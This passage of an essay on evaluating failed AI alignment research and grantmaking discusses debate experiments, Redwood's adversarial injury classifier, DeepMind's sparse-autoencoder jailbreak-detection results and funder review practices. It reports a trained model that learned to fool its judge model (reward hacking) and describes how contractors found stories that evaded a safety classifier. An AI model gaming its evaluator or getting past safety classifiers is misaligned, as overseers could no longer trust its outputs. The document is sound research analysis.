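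This test could have succeeded, because the honest debater could have won and the same experiments had already led to fixes for other tricks. The failure is strong evidence against the hope that debate could verify any conclusion backed by a human-readable argument, however long. If that hope were sound, there should be no general way to defend false answers so that an honest opponent can't refute them. The failure is much weaker evidence against debate when the arguments are short.

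The lesson probably applies beyond debate. Barnes and Christiano thought it might also limit iterated amplification, a proposal for answering hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. But their debaters were people, and AI systems may be better or worse at hiding errors. Outsiders can follow the recipe and study the published arguments. However, when a reader asked whether other physics experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

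### What other researchers did about it

Barnes and Christiano gave up their original hope and turned to other ways of checking what a model has learned, while other researchers tried to repair debate. In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and a second AI, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. A prover that has hidden an error so well that it can't find the error itself can't do this reliably, so it gains nothing by lying.

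The drawback of this protection is that an honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. A conclusion supported by several independent pieces of evidence can be stable, but one that needs all 30 of its steps to be true is much more fragile. The estimator can defeat a fragile argument by doubting every step a little, even if the argument is correct.

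The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three university researchers found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors. So outsiders could check this work, though it took them up to a year. Barnes admired the proof but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, partly because it doesn't resolve the original examples.

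A later failure of the repaired protocol taught much less. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two AI systems to play the prover and the estimator, and the systems settled into useless strategies instead of honest ones. Guan and Hou conclude that training doesn't reliably lead to the behaviour the theory predicts. But they used a model with only a billion parameters, asked it to debate passages of up to several thousand words, and updated the prover at most 20 times. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou argue that the model's size doesn't fully explain the failure, but a reviewer should want to see the same model learn an easier version of the game before accepting this.

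*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger test of a simpler kind of debate. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it for convincing a weaker model, the judge, that its answers were right. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell because it learned to fool the judge. When they added a critic that argued against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the 72.6% peak.

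But this worked only because they limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, even when the solution was correct. The main experiment also allowed only one solution and one criticism, so it didn't test the long arguments that had defeated Barnes and Christiano. Six years later, nobody has shown that debate can handle those arguments in practice, but researchers know what a better protocol has to overcome.

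### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research wanted to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never made a particular kind of mistake. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes the harmless task it chose. One language model reads three sentences of a story and suggests a fourth. Another model, the classifier, blocks any suggestion in which a character gets hurt. The researchers used adversarial training, searching for the classifier's mistakes and training it on them. Contractors first wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier would miss, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. The contractors then wrote more with a tool that suggested words likely to fool the classifier.

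After this training, contractors using the tool took 26 minutes to find a new mistake, up from 13 with the original classifier. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. On ordinary stories, however, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries.

The ordinary stories could hardly have shown success. If the original classifier's true miss rate was 2 in 2,447, it would miss none about 14% of the time by luck alone, so even a perfect score from the final classifier would have been weak evidence of improvement. A perfect score would also have been compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.12%, or one injury in 800, which is far from never.

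Redwood published a reassessment later that year and added a note saying it regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. One of its researchers had spent about 40 minutes with the tool and found a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the story a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

The follow-up also found that the classifier had barely learned from the examples. At an ordinary 50% threshold, it rated over 99% of a held-out set of the contractors' tool-assisted examples as harmless, though about two-thirds described injuries. Redwood thought its models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. It also suspected that the classifier had only become more likely to flag text that looked like the contractors' work. If so, the doubled search times don't show that the classifier had become more reliable in general.

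Redwood rightly didn't think it had demonstrated a negative result, because its own choices in training could explain the failure. A method that works in principle would probably have failed here too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Other researchers can conclude only that this method is unlikely to produce very high reliability if they make many mistakes.

The project taught some specific lessons about designing the next one. Redwood had retrained the model only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could reuse the same few tricks. It had asked them to push the classifier's score as low as possible, and they wrote borderline injuries instead of blatant ones. It had also chosen a task in which a model could fail by misunderstanding a story, whereas the failures Redwood most feared would come from a model capable enough to cause harm deliberately. Its next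 experiments used simpler tasks that a computer could check.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for reading a model's internal activity. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and describes the activity at each moment as a combination of a few of them. Many of the patterns seem to match ideas people recognise, such as a question mark or a particular city. By 2025 interpretability researchers had put a lot of work into these tools without knowing how closely the patterns matched the concepts models use.

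Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a practical test in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They wanted to detect users with harmful intentions, even those who disguised their requests with jailbreaks, wordings that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. They compared a baseline linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, with a classifier that could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's patterns. They trained both on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

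They had expected the autoencoder to do better than the linear probe on unfamiliar examples, because a classifier built from a few meaningful patterns should be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data. But the linear probe scored over 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single autoencoder pattern couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 together could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

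Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction of the activity, to see whether the autoencoder was losing information. Using the reconstruction lowered the score by only 0.0018 on familiar kinds of examples. On unfamiliar ones it lowered the score by 0.048, or by 0.039 after further training, so the autoencoder was apparently discarding useful information.

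The test was mostly fair. The linear probe scored so high that the autoencoder could not have clearly beaten it, but the autoencoder could have matched it, and Smith and colleagues would have considered even a close score a good sign. They also used the autoencoder to clean the data and found that only the harmless examples contained questions, an accidental pattern that the linear probe might otherwise have learned. Some of the linear probe's success therefore came from the autoencoder, though other researchers had found such problems with simpler methods.

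The likelihood ratio is harder to judge because the failure has several possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would work poorly. The autoencoder may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may have represented accidents in the data as clearly as real signs of harm. Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of these causes. Only some of them suggest the whole approach is misguided, and better training could fix the others.

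They therefore said that this result alone would not have made them change direction, but the number of similar results worried them more. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with simple baselines on a wide variety of datasets and found that the autoencoders rarely won. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, members of that team describe how promising results kept disappearing once they looked for a strong baseline, although they had wanted autoencoders to win. Other groups had reported failures at removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour.

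These failures are not fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both probing studies, so a reviewer shouldn't count them as results from two unrelated teams. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a later, different kind of test, in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the true features in advance. Three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Because the features were known to exist, this result supports the explanation that current autoencoders learn concepts badly.

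### Replies from defenders

Some readers thought the DeepMind team had tested autoencoders on the wrong task. One pointed out that autoencoders are meant to find the model's own concepts, which may differ slightly from the human idea of harmful intent. A fairer test might be whether autoencoders can predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request.

Peng, Movva and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. The DeepMind result fits this, since the tool's one clear success was finding the unexpected question marks. But the distinction is convenient for defenders of autoencoders to draw after the negative results are in. They could make it more convincing by predicting which discoveries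 an autoencoder will make that a simpler method will miss.

Sam Marks of Anthropic, who gave a third reply, had never expected autoencoders to give a complete and accurate account of a model, but valued them as a rough way of sorting its activity. Marks's team had used one to make a model rely less on gender when guessing people's professions, without needing data that separated the two. But Marks acknowledged that simply deleting certain words also worked well on that task, and agreed that people who had hoped for a complete account should change their minds a lot.

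The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders, kept autoencoders as one tool among several, and moved on to other questions, such as how two versions of a model differ. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the negative result alongside the successes in DeepMind's safety outputs for the year.

### MIRI's undisclosed research

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began looking for new ways to build capable AI systems whose reasoning people could understand from the start. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default. It feared that an advance could speed up AI capabilities, and it wanted its researchers to think without constantly worrying about what was safe to share. At the end of 2020, it reported that the research had largely failed. Its leaders no longer had enough hope in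 the work to make it their main effort.

A reviewer outside MIRI can't answer most of the five questions. The researchers may have shown their central idea was impossible, or run out of promising things to try. They gave almost no technical detail, so another team could unknowingly spend three years on the same approach. MIRI did change course, ending its technical research in 2024, but by then several other considerations had also made it pessimistic.

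An outsider can still learn a little when capable people give up. Suppose researchers abandon 95% of unsound programmes like this one within three years, and 70% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.36, and someone who gave the approach a 20% chance of being sound should lower that to about 16%. A person who knows the researchers well might reasonably lower it further. But 4 percentage points is very little to learn from three years' work, and few funders would change a decision because of it.

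Secrecy may have been justified if the results really were dangerous, but it still has to count as a drawback. A donor who funded the work partly for what a failure would teach got almost nothing.

### Scoring the four projects

In the table, 2 means yes or strongly, 1 means partly and 0 means no or hardly at all.

| | Debate (2020) | Injury classifier | Sparse autoencoders | MIRI's research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
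| Was success possible in this test? | 2 | 0 | 1 | Unknown |
| Was failure much likelier if the idea is unsound? | 2 | 0 | 1 | Unknown |
| Does the lesson reach beyond the setting? | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unknown |
| Can outsiders check it? | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Did anyone change what they did? | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Verdict | Instructive | Instructive about test design, not about adversarial training | Instructive together with similar studies | Of little use to outsiders |

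Adding up each column would be a mistake. The injury classifier would get 4 points out of 10, mostly for Redwood's openness, but a funder deciding whether to pay for more adversarial training should give the result almost no weight. If a test couldn't have shown success, its failure isn't evidence against the idea, however openly it was reported. The openness is still valuable, because without it nobody outside Redwood would know to disregard the result.

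A reviewer could defend different scores. Someone who thinks AI debaters will be much better than people at finding errors might give the debate experiments a 1 for the likelihood ratio. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) find in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that AI debate helps only if the judge is capable enough. Perhaps more capable judges would also have handled the physics arguments better, though they would still have needed a way to find one error among a hundred steps.

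The score for whether anyone changed course is the easiest to inflate, because a team that loses interest in a subject also changes course. A reviewer should therefore look for a link between the result and the decision. The prover-estimator protocol is good evidence of such a link, because its designers set out to solve the problem that Barnes and Christiano had described. Redwood gets only a 1 because it changed its own plans but there is little sign that others changed theirs.

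### Did the idea fail, or one attempt at it?

Reviewers will disagree most often about whether a failure counts against an idea or only against the way the team tried it. An idea's supporters can nearly always name something the team should have done differently, and they are sometimes right, as with the injury classifier. A reviewer who dismisses every such explanation will abandon good ideas, but one who accepts them all will never count a failure against an idea.

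A series of attempts can help settle this. Suppose an unsound idea always fails, and early attempts at a sound one succeed only 20% of the time because nobody yet knows how to do them well. One failure then lowers the chance that the idea is sound only from 50% to 44%. Ten failures lower it to about 10%, but only if they are independent, which they aren't if the attempts share a flaw. Smith and colleagues argue similarly that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple baselines.

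It also helps to write down exactly which claim is being tested. The DeepMind result is fairly strong evidence against the claim that autoencoders reveal the concepts a model really uses. It is hardly evidence at all against the claim that they are a convenient way to explore unfamiliar data, and the question marks count slightly in favour of that claim. After a failure, supporters may switch from the first claim to the second. The second may well be true, but a funder that paid for work on the first should record that it failed.

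Researchers can sometimes separate the parts of a method and find out which one doesn't work. *Debate with self-play best of N optimization* reports that improving both debaters was no better, within the margin of error, than improving only the one that proposed answers and leaving its critic unchanged. This suggests that in those experiments most of the benefit came from having a critic, and that competition between two improving debaters added little. The null result is useful because it is specific enough for a researcher to act on without deciding whether debate as a whole has failed.

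When a team blames its execution for a failure, the reviewer should ask what it would do differently, how much that would cost, and what result would then persuade it to give up on the idea. Redwood could say in detail what it would do differently, but fixing the problems would have meant nearly starting again, and it thought it could learn faster from simpler tasks. That was a reasonable way to end the project without giving up on the idea. If a team says something different was missing after each failure and never says what would change its mind, the reviewer should start counting the failures against the idea.

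### Hindsight and "we learned a lot"

Once people know that a project failed, the failure tends to look inevitable. One reader of the DeepMind study argued that a classifier built from a few of an autoencoder's patterns can learn only some of what a linear probe can, so it was bound to start at a disadvantage. But before the experiment, Smith and colleagues had expected this restriction to help by keeping the classifier from learning coincidences in the data. Afterward, they said they were much less sure whether even an ideal autoencoder should win. That uncertainty is a more credible sign that they learned something than a confident explanation would have been.

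The opposite problem is a lesson that everyone already believed. If experts give an idea a 5% chance and it fails a good test with a likelihood ratio of 4, the chance falls to 1.3%. Even if the experiment was excellent, hardly anybody will act differently. Critics of Redwood argued that it could have learned some of its lessons by reading earlier work on adversarial examples or talking to specialists. They also thought it had chosen an unusually hard version of the problem, in which an attacker may write anything. Others replied that the approach was still underexplored, and that too much reading can lead researchers to dismiss ideas before trying them.

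The debate experiments taught something new, even though the same objection seems to apply to them. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that an honest debater might sometimes face an impossible task. The experiments showed that this was a practical obstacle, because people could create that situation in ordinary language, on one question after another. Two researchers who had hoped to get round the problem changed their minds.

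A result can also matter when people say they believe something but don't act on it. Many interpretability researchers knew that autoencoders had serious flaws and kept working on them anyway. If a negative result persuades them to work on something else, the reviewer should count that in the project's favor, even if they all say the result didn't surprise them.

"We learned a lot" is a hard claim to reject because it is nearly always true. People who spend two years on a project become better researchers, and Redwood said it had learned a lot about how to run such projects. A reviewer should ask the team to name a decision it would have made before the project, the decision it would make now, and the result that changed it. Redwood can do this for its decisions about how often to retrain a model and what to pay contractors to look for. If a team can mention only experience and closer working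 relationships, the funder has paid for training. That may be worth having, but a fellowship or a smaller project would usually provide it for less.

### Forecasts before and after

A funder can avoid many of these arguments by asking outside experts for estimates before they know the result. The experts need to include some who like the idea, some who don't, and a few who decide where money goes. Each reads the plan and writes down the chance that the idea is sound, the chance that the test will fail if the idea is sound, and the chance that the test will fail if the idea isn't. The ratio of the last two numbers is the likelihood ratio the expert expects from a failure. After the project ends, the experts read the report and give new estimates.

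Take the earlier $500,000 study of whether language models have a shared signature of lying. Suppose three of the experts agree that the test will fail 20% of the time if the signature exists and 80% of the time if it doesn't, so they expect a ratio of 4. The test then fails.

| | Chance of a shared signature, before | Chance after a failure, by their own figures | Chance they give after reading the report |
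|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 37% | 65% |
| Undecided | 50% | 20% | 45% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 6% | 17% |

The experts changed their estimates much less than they expected to. Their new estimates imply a ratio of only about 1.2, so they must have concluded from the report that the test was weaker than planned. Perhaps the team mislabelled some data, or its method narrowly failed to find the planted pattern. The funder should find out what happened, because the experts learned much less from the project than intended. If their estimates had fallen to about 37%, 20% and 6%, the failure would have been as instructive as planned.

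The experts should also say, both times, whether they would put the next $1 million into lie detectors. An estimate can fall from 70% to 37% without changing anyone's answer, while a fall from 35% to 30% can change several. The first answers can be useful before the work starts. If all ten experts give the idea a 5% chance and none would change their plans after a failure, the funder knows it is paying almost entirely for the small chance of success.

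In a year of rapid progress, the experts' opinions may change for reasons unrelated to the project. The funder can account for this by asking the experts for new estimates just before they read the report. If the optimist has already dropped from 70% to 50% because of somebody else's results, the report should get no credit for that drop. Ten experts who each spend three hours on the whole process at $150 an hour would cost $4,500, less than 1% of the study's budget.

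This method measures whether a report changed people's minds, not whether the report was right. Redwood's first announcement made its classifier sound more successful than it was. If experts had believed the announcement, they would have raised their estimates, then lowered them after the reassessment. The funder therefore still needs someone to check the work, and should repeat the survey if the check finds a serious mistake. Experts may also adjust their answers to seem consistent or open-minded, so the team shouldn't see who gave which estimate.

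Forecasts could be most useful for research that nobody can safely publish. MIRI could have let a few outsiders read its work in confidence and released only their estimates. If the readers had lowered the approach's chance of success from 20% to 3%, other researchers would have had a good reason to avoid it, although they wouldn't have known what was wrong with it. If the estimates had stayed near 20%, a donor would have known that three years of work had left the question open.

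## Checking the funder's own record

A funder that collects forecasts about each project can also use them to check its own judgement. A single failed grant rarely shows that the funder chose badly, but 40 grants might. They could show that the funder is too cautious, that its projects are so wild they never had a chance, or that it takes a sensible amount of risk but picks the wrong people and ideas.

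### Counting hits

A funder who practises hits-based giving can choose well for years without a hit, so the obvious check, counting hits, can mislead. If 5% of its grants are hits, 40 grants will produce none 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰), and 60 grants, or three years at 20 a year, will produce none 5% of the time.

Counting hits is also a poor way to compare funders. Suppose a second funder chooses half as well, so only 2.5% of its grants are hits. After 40 grants each, the better funder has more hits 61% of the time, the same number 21% of the time and fewer 18% of the time. They would need about 400 grants each for the better one to be ahead 96% of the time.

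This is a problem for regranting, in which a funder gives budgets to people with specialist knowledge and lets them choose the projects. *Regranting in 2026* recommends increasing the budgets of regrantors who make good grants. But if two regrantors with these hit rates make ten grants each, there is a 46% chance that neither has a hit.

These figures are based on the assumptions that grants succeed or fail independently and that everyone can recognise a hit. In practice a hit may take decades to become obvious. Azoulay and colleagues argue that nobody can measure the frequency of one-in-a-thousand ideas soon enough to help politicians decide whether to keep an agency.

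A simple count also gives a $160 million grant the same weight as a $50,000 one. Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic risk grants over $20 million in 2026, so its largest grants have hardly any results to count yet.

### Reviews of alignment grants

The most useful public review covers a small part of one fund. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at 23 grants the Long-Term Future Fund had made at least two years earlier. Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, usually without contacting anyone, and judged how the project had turned out.

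| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere puts the success rate at 30% to 40%. The table suggests a higher rate, because 11 of the 23 grants (48%), which received 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. If the six unknown projects had all succeeded too, the share would be 74%. Sempere first took missing information as a sign of failure, but follow-up showed that some of these grantees had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work.

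Sempere found the result disappointing at first, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Someone who wants rare, enormous successes could argue that so many modest ones mean the fund took too little risk. The review can't settle this, because Sempere had to rely on the fund's public explanations to learn what it had expected, and found some of them opaque.

Even a clear success can be hard to value. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. The nine videos he released over the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before the grant, so Sempere rated the project more successful than expected. But the most important result, how many viewers became researchers or donors, is unclear.

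Applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed were much more successful. The fund could therefore have improved its record by turning away newcomers, although finding new people was part of its purpose.

Sempere shared a grant-by-grant version with some of the fund's managers but didn't publish it. Most of the grantees had taken reasonable risks, and a mistaken public verdict could have hurt them. This was considerate, but it prevents other funders from learning from the individual failures.

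EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund and is now closing it, says the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Sempere's review covers less than 3% of them, and there appears to be no later public review of the rest. *Review of Past Grants* complains that EA Funds reported its spending but not the results, and singles out a $100,000 grant for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. One odd-looking grant is weak evidence about hundreds of others, but without a proper review, critics will naturally focus on the oddest ones.

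Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, decided against detailed public reviews of its grants in 2018. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explains that the funder had expected to publish a review of each grant but found that close tracking wasn't very informative. Staff would instead talk to grantees about every six months. Davis argues that if a grant with a 50% chance of working fails, the funder shouldn't necessarily change its views about the world or how to give.

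Davis is right about one grant, but the argument doesn't extend to a large group of grants. If 40 grants each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that 12 or fewer succeed is less than 1%. A funder with that record should conclude that its estimates were too high, even if none of the failures was surprising on its own.

Funders can also draw the wrong lesson from a review. Open Philanthropy paid for a programme to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. The programme helped only 58, and the funder declined to renew the grant, largely because American farmers had shown less interest than expected. Two farms from the programme then secured 59 visas for Haitians without the funder's help. Davis acknowledges that the funder may have stopped too soon.

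Coefficient Giving appears to have published no systematic review of its AI safety grants, but it has reviewed other groups of grants. According to *GiveWell's top charities are increasingly hard to beat*, it examined its work on subjects such as criminal justice, immigration and scientific research, and found fewer hits than it had expected. It could presumably review its alignment grants in the same way.

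Other funders have published only partial reviews. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, describes three grants from Manifund's programme that went well. One was $143,200 for researchers to find out whether studying how a network's structure develops during training was a promising approach to alignment. They later published several papers and founded an organisation, Timaeus. Richardson thinks they would probably have found other funding without the grant, but several months later. The assessments of individual grants are fair, but a Manifund employee chose the three grants for a post that also asks for donations, so they don't show how often Manifund's grants succeed.

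Longview Philanthropy did better. Its 2024 report on its public fund gave an update on every grant from the previous year. Its private funds send their reports only to donors, which Longview says lets it support riskier or confidential projects. That may be true, but outsiders can't check whether the extra risk was worthwhile.

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* collects grantees' own reports on their progress in a small programme. One team had found a much faster way to analyse complex medical trials, but switched to AI safety when GPT-4 came out. A reviewer could call this an abandoned project or a successful bet on a team. The funder should therefore decide in advance whether to judge the project or the team.

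The Survival and Flourishing Fund has unusually good material for a review because it already holds its recommenders' numerical estimates for each application. *Closing the LTFF* reports that the same system has distributed over $100 million across several programmes. If someone compared those estimates with what the grantees later achieved, Jaan Tallinn and other donors could give more weight to the recommenders who had judged best.

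### ARPA-E after ten years

ARPA-E has a longer record, and its companies are easier to compare than alignment projects. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 startups that won awards in 2010 and compared them with more than 1,200 other clean energy and environmental startups. ARPA-E had rejected some of these, and some had grants from another part of the Department of Energy.

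From 2011 to 2014, ARPA-E's companies filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar startups, after adjusting for age, type of technology, earlier patents and earlier investment. The plausible range is 1.5 to 3.2 times. Companies with the other energy grants had no such advantage, so public money alone probably doesn't explain it.

The business results were much less clear. ARPA-E's companies were no more likely than similar startups to survive until 2019, be bought or go public. About 52% raised venture capital after 2010, compared with 40% of the ordinary startups, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Because ARPA-E's group had only 25 companies, the data are compatible with it raising anything from 30% less venture capital than similar startups to about five times as much.

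ARPA-E looks better when you compare its award winners with the applicants it turned down, who raised venture capital at roughly a tenth of the rate of ordinary startups. ARPA-E had publicly encouraged these applicants, so they were not its weakest rejects. But Goldstein and colleagues can't tell whether the awards helped the winners or the programme directors recognised better companies. Choosing well would be valuable too, although those companies might have done equally well without the money.

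Patents are also easy to inflate. ARPA-E celebrates them, and its directors can urge teams to file more. Norm Augustine, who chaired the committee that proposed the agency, told Physics Today (*ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, 2020) that inventors in some places file four or five patents where one would do, because it impresses their funder.

The study left out QuantumScape, which may be ARPA-E's biggest success. ARPA-E had funded the Stanford battery research that led to the company, which was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. QuantumScape was not one of the 25 because Goldstein and colleagues counted only companies that already existed when they won an award. This rule made the comparison fairer, but the omission is serious for a funder that depends on a few large successes.

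David Danielson, ARPA-E's first programme director, would rather count companies worth at least $1 billion. In 2020 there were three, worth a total of $8.5 billion, and ARPA-E had spent $3.3 billion since its founding. But other investors had paid for much of that value, and Danielson worked for a firm that had invested in QuantumScape. Counting billion-dollar companies also counts only hits, so it has all the problems described above.

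Alignment funders should copy the comparison with rejected applicants. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could follow the 41 teams it shortlisted for the Alignment Project but didn't fund. If those teams did work as good as the funded teams' with other money, the final round of selection achieved very little. The institute should also follow people and ideas after they leave the original project, because a successful method may end up in a company or laboratory that didn't exist when the grant began.

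### Forecasts as an early check

A funder can check its forecasts long before it can count hits. To do so, it needs an estimate for each grant before the work starts and a definition of success clear enough for someone else to apply.

| Average forecast of success | What happened | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 succeeded, but none mattered much | Too safe |
| 5% | None succeeded, and few of the failures ruled anything out | Too wild |
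| 30% | Only 3 succeeded | Badly chosen, or the forecasts were too optimistic |

The third result would happen by luck less than once in a thousand times. In the second case, having no successes proves little, since it would happen 13% of the time, but the warning sign is that nobody learned anything from the failures.

Open Philanthropy's staff often attached forecasts to their grant recommendations. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that they had made 2,850 by March 2022, on topics from vaccine trials to hen welfare. Staff had marked 743 of them as true or false, and 51% of those came true.

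Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. By this standard the staff did reasonably well. Just over half of their forecasts above 90% came true, but they made only eight such forecasts.

They were less good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²). The staff averaged 0.217, while saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Most forecasts had taken seconds or minutes, so more effort might have improved them, but Prieto wasn't sure it would be worth the time.

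The same score would be terrible for a funder of long shots. If 10% of projects succeed, a grantmaker who forecasts 10% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, even if they can't tell a good project from a bad one. The funder should check whether its grantmakers beat that constant forecast, and whether projects they give a 20% chance succeed more often than those they give 5%.

Grantmakers can improve their scores by predicting easy things, such as whether a well-run organisation will hire somebody within a year. They can also influence the result. In one of Prieto's examples, a grantmaker forecasts an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew a grant, and may later be the person who recommends renewing it. Staff usually scored their own forecasts, and 487 were overdue for scoring. Somebody else should therefore score the forecasts by a fixed date, and at least one forecast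 should be about whether the research will work.

### Other early signs

Several other measures are available within a year or two. All of them are easy to distort once a grantmaker's reputation depends on them.

| Measure | A good sign | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Grants predicted to fail that did | Projects given an 80% chance of failure fail about 80% of the time | Call failures partial successes, or give safe projects low odds |
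| Calibration | Forecasts match results, and projects with better odds do better | Predict easy events and score them generously |
| Failures with a public report | Most have one that another team could use | Publish a page without data, or call fewer projects failures |
| Later grants changed by a failure | The funder can name the result and the decision it changed | Credit the failure with a decision already made |
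| New grants to people whose projects failed | Careful teams get another chance and careless ones don't | Keep funding friends, or hand out token grants |

If 20 projects fail and 12 of them have public reports, the reporting rate is 60%. If the funder then reclassifies five of the unreported failures as partial successes, the rate rises to 80% without any new reports. Someone who didn't choose the grants should therefore decide which projects failed.

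The funder can check whether failures change its later grants by recording its funding plans before it reads a final report. If it already planned to stop funding lie detectors, the failure of one did not cause that decision. But a funder that wants to look responsive could abandon an approach after one weak test, so it should also record why the evidence was strong enough to justify a change.

### When praise for failure protects weak work

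Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because somebody else will bear the cost. If a funder praises every failure as brave, a careless team can present its wasted year as an ambitious bet.

Suppose a funder supports 80 careful teams, each with a 10% chance of success, and 20 careless teams, each with a 2% chance. On average, 72 of the careful teams will fail, as will nearly all the careless ones. Giving every team another grant would keep all the careless teams, while dropping every team that failed would remove about 20 careless teams but also 72 careful ones.

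The funder can do much better by having a reviewer check each failed team's data and records. Suppose the reviewer catches 15 of the careless teams and wrongly condemns four of the careful ones. The funder can then renew most of the careful teams without also renewing most of the careless ones. Asking the five questions about each project helps, because a team that chose a test it could never have passed shouldn't get credit for taking a risk.

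If most grants are expected to fail, a grantmaker with poor judgement can also defend any record as bad luck. *Closing the LTFF* argues that the old fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, so the transition to a new AI fund makes poor judgement harder to detect. A funder should therefore keep records for each grantmaker as well as for the institution, and treat small differences between grantmakers as luck.

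A funder with no failures should worry even more. If ten projects each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about six in a million. A funder that reports such a record either is backing much safer work than it believes or has stopped admitting that projects fail.

Setting a target for failures would be a mistake, because the easiest way to meet it is to fund bad ideas. The funder should also ask how much each project would be worth if it succeeded. A 10% chance of success may be worth funding if the project would make safeguards that survive further training, but not if it would only slightly improve documentation.

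### Outside evaluators

At many funders, the same person can recommend a grant, forecast its result, decide whether the forecast came true and argue for renewal. This is a good reason to bring in an outside reviewer, who should choose a random sample of grants so that the funder can't submit only its favourites.

The evaluator also needs access to confidential reports. Sempere had very little information about grants worth 36% of the money, and an evaluator with the fund's files could probably have classified most of them. At $150 an hour, spending two days on each grant in a sample of 40 would cost $96,000. That is about 0.4% of the value of 40 average grants from the Alignment Project, but nearly 6% for the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grants averaged about $43,000. For grants that small, a few hours each would make more sense.

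Outsiders in a small field are rarely independent. Sempere had to leave out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. An evaluator who hopes for more work from a funder also has a reason to judge it kindly. It would help if several donors paid for the review together and agreed to publish it whatever the findings.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* describes a kind of check that takes less work. The organisation, which advises donors, spent about ten researcher-days on each of several funders, mainly judging how each made decisions. It recommended the Long-Term Future Fund, partly because it knew of no clearly better alternative, but said the fund needed to record more and better reasons for its grants. This kind of review can find bad procedures quickly, but a funder with excellent procedures may still choose projects that achieve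 nothing.

Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the organization approached eight funders working on catastrophic risks in 2026, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready for the next round. The Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds' replacement for the Long-Term Future Fund, has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027. It describes its grants as "tolerant of failure" and promises quarterly reports that assess impact. The fund will be less than a year old at the time of the evaluation, so evaluators won't be able to count its successes, but they can check whether it wrote down what it expected from each grant.
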